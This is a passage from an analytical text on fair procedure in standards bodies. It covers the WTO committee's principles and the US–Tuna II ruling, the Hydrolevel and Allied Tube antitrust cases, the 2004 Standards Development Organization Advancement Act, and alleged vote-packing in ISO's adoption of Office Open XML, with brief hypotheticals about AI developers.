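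Nobody accredits standards bodies as following the principles. ISO, the IEC, ASTM International and others state that they do, and McDaniels and colleagues note that the WTO committee has no role in checking. There is also no outside tribunal for appeals. A participant whose objection a committee ignored can appeal to the body itself, if it has a process for that, as several countries did after ISO's vote on the document format Office Open XML. The WTO hears complaints only from governments against other governments. If a government wins by showing that a standard came from a flawed process, the standard loses its status under the treaty, but the body that wrote it does not have to do anything.

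The principles demand more than ANSI's code does on the content of standards and on developing countries. These requirements are also the hardest to verify. An auditor can check whether a body answered a letter, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a standard stifles innovation. Wijkström and McDaniels doubt that any body could satisfy all six principles completely. They cite standards for measuring carbon footprints, where disagreement in an international committee delayed work so much that private and national standards risked becoming entrenched first.

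### The dispute over dolphin-safe tuna

The principles had been in place for twelve years before a WTO ruling gave them much legal weight. In the eastern Pacific, tuna often swim below dolphins, and some fishing crews catch the tuna by setting nets around the dolphins. American rules did not allow tuna caught this way to carry a "dolphin-safe" label. Mexico, whose fleet used the method, challenged these rules at the WTO in 2008, in a case now known as US–Tuna II.

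Mexico argued, among other things, that the United States should have based its dolphin-safe label on an existing international standard, the definition used by the Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program (AIDCP). Crowley and Howse's *Tuna–Dolphin II* describes the AIDCP as a regional intergovernmental regime. Tuna caught by setting nets on dolphins could qualify as dolphin-safe under its definition. In 2011, a WTO panel agreed that this was a relevant international standard but found that Mexico had not shown it to be an effective and appropriate way to meet American aims. Both countries appealed.

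In its May 2012 report, the WTO Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panels, first considered whether the standard was international. The treaty does not define "international standard", so the Appellate Body combined the treaty's other definitions with those in an ISO and IEC terminology guide. It concluded that an international standard must come from a body that has "recognized activities in standardization" and is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members.

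The AIDCP failed the requirement of openness. New countries could join only if the existing parties agreed by consensus to invite them. Mexico argued that the invitation was a formality and that no other country had expressed interest in joining. The Appellate Body replied that an invitation is a formality only if it follows automatically once a WTO member asks, and Mexico had not shown that it did. The AIDCP was therefore not an international body, and the United States had no duty to use its standard. The Appellate Body did not need to decide whether the standard would have protected dolphins well enough.

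Mexico lost this point because the AIDCP's members had the power to turn a country away, although nobody had shown that they had ever done so. An AI standards body whose founding companies decide who may join would have the same difficulty, even if they had accepted every applicant so far.

The United States still lost part of the case because the Appellate Body found that US labeling rules discriminated against Mexican tuna. The two countries later litigated over whether an amended version of the rules was even-handed.

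### What legal weight the principles gained

In an earlier dispute, decided in 2002, a WTO panel had called the committee's decision a "policy statement of preference". In 2012, the Appellate Body gave the decision more weight, classifying it as a "subsequent agreement", a term from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties for a later agreement among the parties about how to interpret or apply a treaty. It reasoned that every WTO member sits on the committee, that the committee had acted by consensus after the treaty was concluded, and that the decision was meant to clarify the meaning of international standards in the treaty.

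This allowed the Appellate Body to use the principles to interpret the treaty. It held that a standards body must be open at every stage of a standard's development, and that admission rules count against the body if they disadvantage some countries in practice, even if they look neutral. A body that follows the principles can also more easily show that its standardization work is "recognized". It can be recognized even if it has developed only one standard, provided other evidence supports recognition.

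The ruling did not make all six principles conditions of international status. Japan had argued that no standard should qualify if its authors disregarded them, but the Appellate Body said the decision's influence would depend on how directly it bears on the term in dispute. It also left open whether an international standard must rest on consensus. In the 2002 dispute, over a European Union rule that only one species of fish could be sold as preserved sardines, the Appellate Body had held that a document could be a standard under the treaty without consensus. Peru successfully relied in that case on a standard covering 21 species from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the United Nations food standards body. Openness therefore has a firmer legal basis as a requirement than consensus, which is central to ANSI's code.

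The test of openness is so demanding that the WTO itself would fail it, as a legal scholar pointed out in *Tuna* (2012). The same scholar argued that the benchmark used in standard-setting is in many respects better than the one for formal international law. The comparison with the WTO is loose, because the test is whether existing WTO members can join a standards body, not whether any country can join the WTO. Wijkström and McDaniels note that many well-known bodies charge membership fees or make new members wait. On a strict reading, a body would not be open if even one country could not afford its fee, which would disqualify many of the bodies that governments already rely on.

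### How trade agreements use the principles

Governments have also written the principles into regional trade agreements. McDaniels and colleagues examined 260 such agreements in force at the end of 2017. Of these, 200 dealt with technical barriers to trade, and 55 of those committed the parties to the six principles. The first was the 2002 agreement between the European Union and Chile.

These agreements changed who has to apply the principles. The WTO committee had addressed them to standards bodies, without obliging governments to do anything. In 41 of the 55 agreements, governments must use them to determine whether an international standard exists. In most of the others, governments promise to apply or have regard to them. McDaniels and colleagues describe this as hardening the principles, but none of the agreements explains how a government should assess a standard against them. A government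 that wants to reject a standard can probably find some principle that the body that wrote it did not fully meet. The study covers only the texts of agreements, so it does not show whether regulators chose different standards as a result.

Use of the principles in trade agreements varies widely. The United States included them in 10 agreements, or 83 percent of those that dealt with technical barriers to trade. The European Union included them in only 3, or about 10 percent. This difference reflects a long-running disagreement about which bodies should count as international standards bodies.

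### Whether ISO and the IEC should have priority

In trade talks that began in 2001, one group of governments wanted the WTO to name the relevant international bodies. The European Union, India, Switzerland and several others submitted a proposal on the subject in 2011. Supporters of naming argued that competing bodies would produce conflicting requirements, which would split markets and make it easier for protectionist interests to capture regulators. They also argued that companies and other interested groups would have more reason to take part if governments relied on a few bodies.

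Opponents replied that a standard's relevance depends on its content and the regulator's goal. They argued that naming a body would endorse all its standards in advance, including any that served only a few countries. They also doubted that a handful of bodies could cover every product. Weiss (2016) set out the American position in an article first published in ASTM's magazine in 2011. In his view, the principles show that a body's process matters rather than its name, and a fixed list would give both listed and unlisted bodies less reason to follow them.

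The United States and Europe both had interests at stake. ANSI alone represents the United States at ISO and the IEC, while each European country has its own national body. A process-based approach also lets American organizations such as ASTM present their standards as international. Weiss accused the European Union of trying to "internationalize" its regional standards and called this the greatest single cause of regulatory divergence in the world.

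The Tuna ruling gives each side some support. The Appellate Body observed that the treaty does not list standards bodies and appears intended to encourage new ones, which helps organizations outside ISO and the IEC. But it also treated participation by a large number of countries as evidence that a body's work is recognized, and ISO can show such participation more easily than most. The Appellate Body did not decide whether an organization is open to the "relevant bodies" of all WTO members if it admits individuals and companies from anywhere instead of national delegations.

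The talks faded without a decision, and governments have since settled the matter differently in their own agreements. McDaniels and colleagues found only 11 agreements that named particular bodies, and 5 of those did so only for certain products. Most of South Korea's agreements that cite the principles use the American wording, but its agreement with the European Union names ISO, the IEC and the International Telecommunication Union as the relevant bodies for electronics safety.

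## Hydrolevel and Allied Tube: abuse of procedure in US courts

ANSI can withdraw its approval of a standard, and a WTO ruling can deprive a standard of its status under the treaty, but neither compensates a company for lost sales. In the United States, a company harmed by an abuse of standards procedure can sue under antitrust law. The leading cases are two Supreme Court decisions from the 1980s: Hydrolevel, about a letter interpreting a boiler code, and Allied Tube, about a packed meeting.

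The main statute is the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against any benefit to competition. A winning plaintiff can normally recover treble damages, or three times its losses. Standards work is awkward to judge under this law because competitors sit on a committee together and agree on which products qualify.

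### Hydrolevel and the letter about boilers

A low-water fuel cutoff stops the fuel supply to a heating boiler when its water runs low, because the boiler could otherwise overheat or explode. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) boiler code required a cutoff that acted when the water fell to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), 46 states and all but one of the Canadian provinces had adopted the code, so a manufacturer whose product did not comply was at a great disadvantage.

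McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for decades with a cutoff that used a floating bulb. In the mid-1960s, Hydrolevel began selling one that used a fixed probe. Water in a boiler surges and bubbles, so its level could seem to drop below the probe when there was still plenty. Hydrolevel therefore added a short time delay to prevent needless shutdowns. In early 1971, Brooklyn Union Gas, a longtime M&M customer, switched to Hydrolevel.

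John James, a vice president of M&M, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee in charge of that part of the code. He and other M&M officials met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, an executive at a boiler insurance company. James and Hardin then helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay complied with the code, in terms they expected to produce a negative answer. The letter went out under the name of another M&M vice president. ASME's staff routinely passed such questions to the subcommittee's chairman, so Hardin answered a question he had helped write.

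ASME's procedures allowed a chairman to reply without consulting the subcommittee if he treated the reply as an "unofficial communication". A full-time ASME employee signed Hardin's text without checking it and sent it on ASME stationery. The letter warned that a time delay might let the water fall to a dangerous level. M&M instructed its sales staff to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device violated the code. The appeals court later pointed out that the letter's warning did not follow from the code, because a manufacturer could place the cutoff high enough to stop the fuel in time even after a delay.

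A balanced committee vote could not have prevented this, because the harm came from one man's interpretation of the code, which changed none of its text and was never put to a vote. Safeguards on the adoption of a standard, such as ANSI's balance rule, are of limited use if an interested participant can later decide what the standard means. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) is more careful about interpretations. According to the trade magazine Electrical Contractor, it requires the entire responsible committee to vote on formal interpretations, and it discourages members from interpreting a code unless they make clear that the opinion is personal.

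Hydrolevel learned of the letter months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. By then, James had become the subcommittee's chairman. In June 1972, ASME wrote that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it confirmed the "intent" of the earlier letter and added a warning that James had suggested. Customers remained reluctant to buy. After the *Wall Street Journal* described Hydrolevel's difficulties in 1974, an ASME committee investigated and concluded that all the society's officials had acted properly. The committee did not discover that James had helped write the inquiry. His role became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued a few months later. Before the trial, it sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

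### Why the Court held ASME liable

M&M settled for $725,000 and Hardin's employer for $75,000. ASME lost at trial, and the court entered a judgment of about $7.5 million against it. The appeals court upheld liability but found the damages excessive and ordered them recalculated. ASME argued that it should not be liable for conduct it had neither approved nor benefited from.

The Supreme Court ruled against ASME by six votes to three. Four justices joined Justice Blackmun's majority opinion. Chief Justice Burger agreed only with the result, on the narrower ground that the jury had found that ASME ratified or adopted its volunteers' conduct. Blackmun relied on the rule of apparent authority, under which an organization is responsible for what its representatives do while they appear to be acting for it. Customers believed Hardin's letter because it seemed to come from ASME. Blackmun was also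 concerned that if a standards body were liable only for acts it had approved, it would have an incentive not to find out what its volunteers were doing.

Justice Powell, who dissented, thought liability was unfair to a nonprofit society that received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone. He doubted that such a society could protect itself and suggested that it might stop answering questions. The majority replied, persuasively, that ASME had already improved its procedures because of the lawsuit. It had begun to publish its interpretations, and had found and corrected a few technical errors while reviewing them. Powell also objected that M&M had gained from the fraud but settled for only about a tenth of the original judgment against ASME, which was harder to answer.

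The ruling does not make a standards body liable whenever an interpretation hurts a manufacturer. Blackmun noted that the Court was not considering a good-faith interpretation reasonably supported by health or safety concerns. If the subcommittee had honestly concluded that time delays were dangerous, Hydrolevel would have had a much weaker case.

### Allied Tube and the packed meeting

Electrical conduit is tubing that protects the wires inside walls and floors. Carlon made it from the plastic PVC and competed with manufacturers of steel conduit. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Indian Head Inc v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation* (1987), named after Carlon's parent company, describes the dispute. Carlon claimed that its product was more flexible than steel, cheaper to install and less likely to short-circuit. But burning PVC can give off toxic smoke, and the trial judge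 told the jury that this concern had a scientific basis.

In 1978, Carlon asked the NFPA to include PVC conduit in its National Electrical Code. Of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, 45 had adopted the code by 1982, 26 of them without changes.

A technical panel considered the proposal first. No interest could hold more than one-third of the panel's seats, which is also ANSI's usual limit for safety standards. The panel rejected the proposal, then approved it in December 1979 after further fact-finding and demonstrations. The decision then went to the NFPA's annual meeting, where a majority of the members present could overturn it. Anyone who had been a member for 30 days could vote, and there was no limit on the share of votes an interest could hold.

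Allied Tube & Conduit, the largest American producer of steel conduit, arranged for 155 people to join the NFPA and attend the May 1980 meeting in Boston. They included employees, sales agents and the wife of the national sales director. Allied spent more than $100,000 on their memberships and expenses. Other steel companies also recruited people, which brought the industry's total to 230 votes. Allied gave its recruits a seating plan, and group leaders with walkie-talkies told them how to vote. Few of the recruits had the technical documents needed to follow the debate, and none spoke against the proposal.

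The meeting voted 394 to 390 to send the proposal back to the panel, and so kept PVC conduit out of the 1981 code. If five of the 230 recruited voters had stayed home, the motion would have failed. Carlon had not recruited any voters, partly because its campaign coordinator had thought the rules did not permit such a motion. By the time Carlon learned otherwise, in mid-April, it was too late for new members to qualify to vote.

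Carlon appealed to the NFPA's board, which found that the steel companies had circumvented the rules but not violated them, and denied the appeal. A request for a temporary amendment also failed. The NFPA later changed its rules to prevent a repeat of the vote, and its 1984 code allowed PVC conduit in low buildings.

Carlon also sued. The jury found that Allied had "subverted" the NFPA's process and unreasonably restrained trade. It put Carlon's lost profits at $3.8 million, which trebling would raise to $11.4 million. The trial judge set the verdict aside, but the Court of Appeals reinstated it. The Supreme Court affirmed by seven votes to two in June 1988 (Ballotpedia, *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc. (1988)*).

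### Why following the rules was no defense

Allied argued that it had followed the NFPA's rules, that it was at least partly motivated by a real safety concern, and that scientific evidence supported the result. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit refused to let a company use literal compliance as a "shield" for packing a meeting. The NFPA's procedures were supposed to show whether there was consensus. The court found that 230 people recruited for a single vote, few of whom had the knowledge or inclination to make up their own minds, had given the steel industry a disproportionate voice.

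The transcript of the oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation vs. Indian Head, Inc* (1988) shows that several justices were skeptical. One remarked that anyone who packed a meeting in Congress or at the Iowa caucuses would be admired as a clever politician. Justice Scalia asked how packing a meeting could make the exclusion of a product unreasonable, since the exclusion has the same effect on competition whether or not the meeting was packed.

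Fredric Yerman, Carlon's lawyer, replied that the law lets committees of competitors exclude products because standards based on merit benefit competition, and those benefits outweigh the harm. If competitors manipulate the process so that merit no longer decides the result, the harm remains without the benefit that justified it. This seems to be the best explanation of why antitrust law is concerned with procedure.

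The limit of legitimate campaigning is less clear. One justice asked whether it would have been subversion if the steel companies had only telephoned existing members in their industry and urged them to come. Yerman thought probably not, though 230 existing members would have changed the result as much as 230 new ones. The distinction makes more sense if the wrong lies in changing who gets to decide, since Allied brought in voters who had no other reason to belong to the NFPA and paid their way.

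The Court of Appeals also rejected the safety evidence as a defense, without deciding whether PVC conduit was safe. Allied's lawyer told the Supreme Court that the vote had led the NFPA to reconsider a danger it had underestimated, and cited the height limit in the 1984 code. He may have been right about the danger, but Allied could have made the same argument openly at the meeting, where members who knew the subject could have answered it.

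The NFPA's appeals process did not solve the problem. Allied's lawyer pointed out that the jury had found Carlon's appeal "full and effective", but Carlon still lost it. The board found that nobody had violated the rules, which shows that procedural appeals are of limited use when the rules have a loophole.

### Why a standards body is not a legislature

Allied's main defense was that it had been lobbying. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases of the 1960s, the Sherman Act does not apply to attempts to persuade the government, even if the purpose is to hurt competitors. In Noerr, railroads had run a deceptive publicity campaign for laws restricting trucking companies, and the Court held that this did not violate the Act. Allied argued that governments adopted the electrical code so routinely that influencing the NFPA was a way of influencing them. The trial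 judge agreed.

The Court of Appeals disagreed, mainly because legislators are accountable to voters and the NFPA's members are not. It also saw no workable way to decide how many governments must adopt a code, or how closely they must follow it, for its authors to count as a legislature. And Allied could have taken its case directly to state and local governments. According to its own survey, more than half of them had amended the code or declined to adopt it.

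The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law, had urged the court to rule this way. In their *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae* (1986), they noted that Allied had taken the opposite position in an earlier lawsuit, where it served Allied's interests to argue that the doctrine did not protect the NFPA.

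According to Lexplug's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc*, a summary of the case, the doctrine gives no protection when the private action itself directly harms competition. Carlon sought damages only for that kind of harm, namely sales it lost because exclusion from the code hurt its product's reputation, including in places where the law allowed PVC conduit. It did not claim for sales lost because governments had adopted the code. The Supreme Court's ruling against Allied therefore does not establish that a company can recover its losses when a rigged standard becomes law, although those losses may be much larger than the kind Carlon claimed.

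### What competitors may do together

Yerman called private standards bodies "walking conspiracies", since their members decide which competitors' products to allow. Courts tolerate this cooperation because standards give buyers useful information and can increase competition. In return, participants must let the committee decide on the merits.

Companies that take part in standard-setting do not have to be disinterested. Justice Scalia asked about companies that hoped to keep out a rival, but shared accurate safety data and took public speaking courses to present it better. Yerman had no objection, and he told Justice O'Connor that they could also publish a joint pamphlet. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission also considered it generally lawful to give a standards body accurate information about the dangers of a competitor's product. Yerman was more doubtful about companies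 that deliberately submitted false data.

A fair procedure does not guarantee that a standard is lawful. To win an antitrust case over an unfair procedure, a plaintiff must still show harm to competition, so antitrust law is a better remedy for companies like Carlon than for the public. If a committee ignored a fire researcher's evidence that an alarm was too slow, the researcher would probably have no antitrust claim, even if many people were at risk.

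### What the 2004 Act protects

Congress reduced the legal risk for standards bodies with the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act (*Public Law 108-237*, 2004), which gives them protections that joint research and production ventures already had. The U.S. Code's *Rule of reason standard* requires courts to judge a standards body's development work under the rule of reason. A body can also limit its exposure to actual rather than treble damages. The Department of Justice explains that joint ventures obtain this limit by filing a notification with the government. The Act also has special rules about who pays attorneys' fees. According to the law firm Venable (2004), these rules were among the measures meant to make dissatisfied losing parties less likely to sue.

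To qualify, a body must develop voluntary consensus standards under procedures that meet the federal government's criteria. Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *Antitrust Laws Amended* traces these criteria to the 1998 version of *Circular A-119*, which contained the five requirements. The Act thus gives bodies a specific legal reward for fair procedure, and that reward is at stake in the suit over cybersecurity testing standards.

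The companies on the committees get none of these protections. The FTC notes that the Act's definition of a standards development organization excludes the parties participating in it. The attorneys Robinson and Zuk explain that the limit on damages covers the organization and its full-time employees, but not participating companies. A separate provision in the U.S. Code leaves the legal standard for judging participants' conduct unchanged. If the Act had been in force in the 1970s, ASME might have owed Hydrolevel only its actual losses, as long as ASME had qualified and filed the notice. The Act would not have reduced M&M's or Allied's liability.

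Venable reports that the exclusion of participants drew significant criticism. Allied had made a related argument in its own case, that fear of treble damages could discourage companies from joining standards work and funding costly safety research. The concern is reasonable, since a company that takes part honestly can still be sued by a competitor whose product failed. But in both cases the abuse began with companies that stood to profit, and removing their liability would have protected those best able to prevent it. The exclusion also partly answers Powell's objection in Hydrolevel, because the heavier penalty now falls on the companies.

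### Public safety as a reason not to compete

Companies that want to hold back a dangerous product also face an older Supreme Court ruling. The National Society of Professional Engineers' ethics rule barred members from quoting prices before a client had hired them, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978)*. The society defended the rule by arguing that competitive bidding endangered public safety. The Court rejected this defense by eight votes to none, according to Ballotpedia's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978)*.

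Justice Stevens's opinion did not dispute that unsafe engineering is dangerous. According to Lexplug's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, courts applying the rule of reason may consider only whether a restraint promotes or suppresses competition, not whether competition itself is desirable. Congress had already decided that in the Sherman Act, so the society's argument was a "frontal assault" on the law's basic policy. Yerman cited the case when Scalia suggested that the steel companies had sincerely believed PVC conduit was unsafe.

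Suppose three AI developers each have a model that can find unknown security flaws in hospital software, and they agree not to release them. They may sincerely believe that a race to release such models would lead to deaths. Under Professional Engineers, this belief would probably not be a sufficient defense, because it amounts to saying that competition is too dangerous. The developers would need to show that their agreement benefited competition. Approval from a standards body with excellent procedures might help them, but the 2004 Act would not protect them as participants.

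A standard for testing such models would be easier to defend than an agreement not to sell them. Buyers could use it to see which models had adequate safeguards, and each developer would be free to meet it. The standard would be harder to defend if the developers wrote a test they knew no model could pass, or promised one another not to release a model that failed.

Developers have safer ways to hold back a model. A developer that decides without any understanding with its rivals has not made the agreement that a conspiracy under the Sherman Act requires. Developers could also jointly ask Congress to prohibit the release of such models, and the Noerr-Pennington doctrine would protect the request even if the law would hurt their competitors. A court might distinguish an agreement about a dangerous AI capability from one about engineers' prices, but developers who relied on that would risk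 treble damages.

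## Office Open XML at ISO: packed committees and failed appeals

The steel companies in Allied Tube packed one meeting of an American association. In 2007 and 2008, critics accused Microsoft of doing something similar on a much larger scale to get ISO and the IEC to adopt the file format of its Office programs. Countries, not companies, vote in both bodies, so anyone who wants to influence the result has to work through dozens of national committees.

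### Two formats for the same documents

A document format defines how a program stores text, tables and formulas in a file, so that other programs can open it. ISO and the IEC already had a standard for office documents, the OpenDocument Format, which IBM and other Microsoft competitors supported. Brown noted in *Frequently Asked Questions regarding DIS-29500 Ballot Resolution Meeting* (2007) that every national body voting on OpenDocument had approved it. Microsoft wanted the same status for its own format, Office Open XML. ISO approval was likely to help the company win government contracts, according to InternetNews' *ISO Dissenters Fire Back at Microsoft Decision* (2008).

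Microsoft first took its specification to Ecma International, an industry association that publishes standards. Ecma adopted it in December 2006, by which time it had grown to about 6,000 pages. Ecma then submitted it to ISO and the IEC's joint committee for information technology through the fast track, which lets certain outside organizations submit a finished standard. National bodies have one month to point out conflicts with existing standards and five months to vote. They then normally meet to agree on changes, and can change their votes within 30 days of the meeting.

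### How countries vote

Each country's national body decides how to reach its position. In the United States, the executive board of a committee on information technology standards cast the vote. NIST, a member of that board, thought the government should stay neutral unless a serious technical problem proved impossible to resolve.

Each country also chooses whether to be a participating member of the joint committee, which obliges it to vote, or merely an observer. All national bodies may vote on a fast-track draft, but participating members have more influence because the draft must pass two tests:

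- At least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members must be in favor.
- No more than one-quarter of all the votes cast by national bodies may be against.

Abstentions don't count in either test. Cover Pages' *Ballot Close on ISO/IEC DIS 29500* (2007) reproduces ISO's announcement that the draft had failed both tests in September 2007. ISO (2008) announced the following April that the draft had passed both.

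| Test | Required | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members in favor | At least 66.7% | 53% | 75% |
| All national bodies against | At most 25% | 26% | 14% |

In September, 51 countries voted yes, 18 voted no and 18 abstained. If one opponent had abstained instead, the draft would have passed the second test with exactly 25 percent against. It was further from passing the first test, where it won 17 of the participating members' 32 votes and needed 22.

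### Late arrivals in Sweden and Norway

Sweden's working group had discussed Office Open XML for six months, and most of its members seemed likely to reject it. More than 20 companies, many with strong links to Microsoft, joined in the days before the decisive meeting in August 2007, according to The Local's *Microsoft accused of buying Swedish votes* (2007). Some signed up as the meeting began. A seat cost 15,000 kronor (about $2,000), plus a general membership fee. The enlarged group approved the format by 25 votes to 6, with 3 abstentions.

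A Microsoft employee had e-mailed partner companies asking them to join and offering marketing help and extra support. According to Microsoft's *Open XML*, the e-mail went to two partners and violated company policy, and the employee withdrew it within hours. BetaNews' *Swedish Standards Vote on OOXML Declared Invalid, SIS to Abstain* (2007) reports that another Microsoft manager said the offer had included money but implied that none had been paid.

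The Swedish Standards Institute annulled the vote. The Register's *SIS nixes OOXML approval* (2007) reported that the institute's only stated reason was evidence that one participant had voted more than once. The recruitment was within the rules, and an institute spokeswoman told The Local that "both sides joined very late". There was no time for another meeting before the international deadline, so the institute said it would abstain. If Sweden would otherwise have voted no, the abstention still helped Microsoft, because abstentions do not count against a draft. The institute later changed its rules to require members to take part in the work before voting.

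Norway's committee grew from six or seven members to 30, and all the original members opposed the format. Norway voted no in 2007. In 2008, the national body's administration switched the vote to yes even though most of the committee still wanted to vote no, so packing does not explain the change.

### Eleven new participating members

Countries could also upgrade their status in the joint committee shortly before the vote. Computerworld's *Critics* reported that the number of participating members had risen from 30 to 41 in six months. The newcomers were Côte d'Ivoire, Cyprus, Ecuador, Jamaica, Lebanon, Malta, Pakistan, Trinidad and Tobago, Turkey, Uruguay and Venezuela. *Failed Microsoft Diplomacy* (2007), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, compared the new members to small landlocked states that joined the international whaling body at the request of Japan or Greenpeace.

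Nine of the eleven newcomers voted yes in September, Ecuador voted no, and Trinidad and Tobago abstained. Without them, participating members would have opposed the draft by 14 votes to 8. Their votes raised support from 36 to 53 percent, still too little for approval.

Many newcomers also joined the subcommittee responsible for document formats, and this disrupted its other work. A ballot was valid only if at least half of the participating members responded, even if only to abstain. The United Kingdom had objected to this rule when the joint committee agreed on it. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 22's *UK concerns on the resolution 12B given in SC22 N3684* cites a ballot in another subcommittee in which 13 of 25 participating members had voted, the minimum required. In the document subcommittee, important ballots now failed because too few members responded. In *Report on WG1 activity*, Bryan (2007),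 the outgoing head of one of the subcommittee's working groups, complained of "standardization by corporation" and wrote that about two-thirds of the new members were ignoring their duty to vote.

Andrew Updegrove, a lawyer whose firm represented the consortium behind OpenDocument, thought the newcomers had joined only to support Microsoft. In *Name’n and Shame’n Where the Credit is Due*, he reported that eight of the eleven had failed to vote in a later ballot, and that seven of those eight had approved Office Open XML. Rick Jelliffe, a document format expert whom Microsoft had once offered to pay to correct Wikipedia articles about its format, replied in the comments. He listed eleven countries that had joined the subcommittee earlier and had no record of voting on its other drafts. Five had supported Microsoft's format, five had opposed it and one had abstained. Jelliffe concluded that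 the problem was countries on both sides that cared only about the two rival formats. His figures make the newcomers' failure to vote later weaker evidence of their motives, but they do not explain why nine of the ten newcomers that took a side in September supported Microsoft's format.

### A thousand responses in five days

The September votes came with 3,500 comments. Removing duplicates left just over 1,000 issues, and Ecma proposed 1,027 responses, most of them changes to the text. Delegates from 33 countries (the count in Linux Pro Magazine's *OOXML*) met in Geneva from February 25 to 29, 2008 to decide on the responses. The press and observers could not attend. South Africa later calculated that 40 hours of meetings allowed less than two and a half minutes per response.

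The delegates discussed the issues that national bodies considered most important and voted in writing on the remaining responses. Each delegation could approve or reject each one, or abstain. The delegations agreed to this procedure by 29 votes to none, with 2 abstentions. By South Africa's count, they discussed only 67 responses. Brazil counted 189 as "addressed", most of them in blocks without discussion, and 838, or 82 percent, as decided by the written vote.

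South Africa pointed out that the delegates had modified virtually every response they discussed. If the responses they didn't discuss were of similar quality, the written vote approved hundreds of changes that discussion would have improved. But the delegates had chosen which responses to prioritize, so the ones they discussed were probably more contentious than average.

Brazil had a more specific complaint about due process. Its delegates tried to present a proposal on the first day, but the chair asked them to discuss it with other delegations first. When they were ready on Friday, he refused to let them present it, citing lack of time. Members of Ecma's delegation, who represented no country, had earlier given half-hour speeches.

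Microsoft's *The Open XML Ballot Resolution Meeting (BRM) Was An Unqualified Success* cited the record number of national delegations and the months of consultation before the meeting, and argued that the changes had greatly improved the specification. Denmark and the Czech Republic were evidently persuaded, and switched their votes from no to yes, according to ABC News' *Voting Continues on Microsoft's OOXML*.

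Only countries that had voted or abstained in September could change their votes, so no further newcomers could affect the result. The eleven earlier newcomers may not have been decisive either. If 32 participating members again voted yes or no, 75 percent support means 24 to 8. Subtracting the newcomers' September votes leaves 15 to 7, or 68 percent, just above the threshold. This estimate is rough because the newcomers could change their votes too, and it cannot show whether recruitment inside national committees changed the votes of long-standing members.

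### Four appeals

Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed by the deadline of June 2, 2008. The chief executives of ISO and the IEC, Alan Bryden and Aharon Amit, reviewed the appeals and recommended that they go no further. Groklaw's *OOXML Appeals* (2008) reproduces the appeals and the replies. The table lists the main complaints.

| Complaint | Raised by | Chief executives' reply |
|---|---|---|
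| Officials should have held a meeting about conflicts with existing standards | South Africa | The rules left this to the officials' judgment |
| The Geneva meeting was too short and left most responses undiscussed | Brazil, South Africa, Venezuela | The delegates had agreed to the voting procedure |
| The final text did not appear within a month of the meeting | All four | "Correct but irrelevant" |
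| Large multinational companies had too much influence | South Africa, Venezuela | The process followed the rules, and the rest was for national bodies to judge by voting |

The chief executives' defense of the Geneva procedure was reasonable, since no delegation had voted against it. But Brazil had already argued in its appeal that the delegates chose the procedure only as the least bad option.

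Their answer on the missing text was harder to accept. The rules required the subcommittee to distribute the final text within a month, and India argued that it could not decide whether to appeal against a text it had not seen. The chief executives replied that countries had voted on the original draft and the changes agreed in Geneva, so they did not need a revised text. National bodies therefore had 30 days to work out how hundreds of changes would affect a document of about 6,000 pages.

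South Africa had complained that multinational companies could influence many national bodies and produce block votes. The reply to this complaint was partly circular, because if the complaint was right, the outcome of the vote could not show that the process had been fair.

Bryden and Amit were not fully independent reviewers, because staff from their own organizations had helped decide not to hold the meeting on conflicts. Two management boards on which national bodies sit, one at ISO and one at the IEC, made the final decision. According to the joint statement reproduced in *ISO and IEC Reject OOXML Appeals*, none of the appeals won support from two-thirds of the boards' members, as the rules required for further processing. An appeal could therefore fail even if most board members wanted to pursue it. No conciliation panel examined the four complaints, and the boards cleared the standard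 for publication on August 15, 2008.

A legal challenge in the United Kingdom also failed. A group of software users asked the High Court to review the British national body's decision to vote yes, but the judge found no arguable breach of its procedures or of procedural fairness.

### Openness and late recruitment

Critics believed that Microsoft had bought the appearance of consensus. The company replied that the rules allowed it to recruit interested organizations and that its opponents did the same. According to Microsoft, IBM had called many of the same Swedish companies to ask them to vote no, Google had joined the Swedish group late, and the software company Red Hat had joined an American committee just to oppose the format. The WTO principle of openness also supports letting countries in at every stage.

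South Africa proposed that countries keep the right to join at any time but take part for a set period before voting on a fast-track draft. This would have made last-minute packing much harder, although a company that planned far enough ahead could still have packed a committee. The document sent to the boards marked the proposal "not germane", presumably because it asked for a new rule rather than a remedy in the case.

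A waiting period would also have excluded countries with good reasons to join late. Venezuela was one of the eleven newcomers and voted yes in September 2007, but it later appealed against the result and complained about committee packing.

### What ISO and the IEC changed

ISO and the IEC said they would use the experience to improve their procedures, but the first changes mostly confirmed what they had done. In November 2008, their joint committee resolved that competing standards are sometimes justified and that national bodies should judge each one on its merits. A group working on its rules recommended that future fast-track meetings deal with all comments in a single session open to every national body, much as in Geneva. Updegrove objected that this in effect endorsed the way the Geneva meeting had been run. However, the joint committee put its own subcommittee in charge of maintaining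 the standard, although Ecma had proposed to maintain it.

The dispute also reduced ISO's authority. In September 2008, public-sector open-source representatives from Brazil, South Africa, Venezuela, Ecuador, Cuba and Paraguay declared that they would no longer consider ISO standards automatically valid for government use.

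## Cryptography standards and the US National Security Agency

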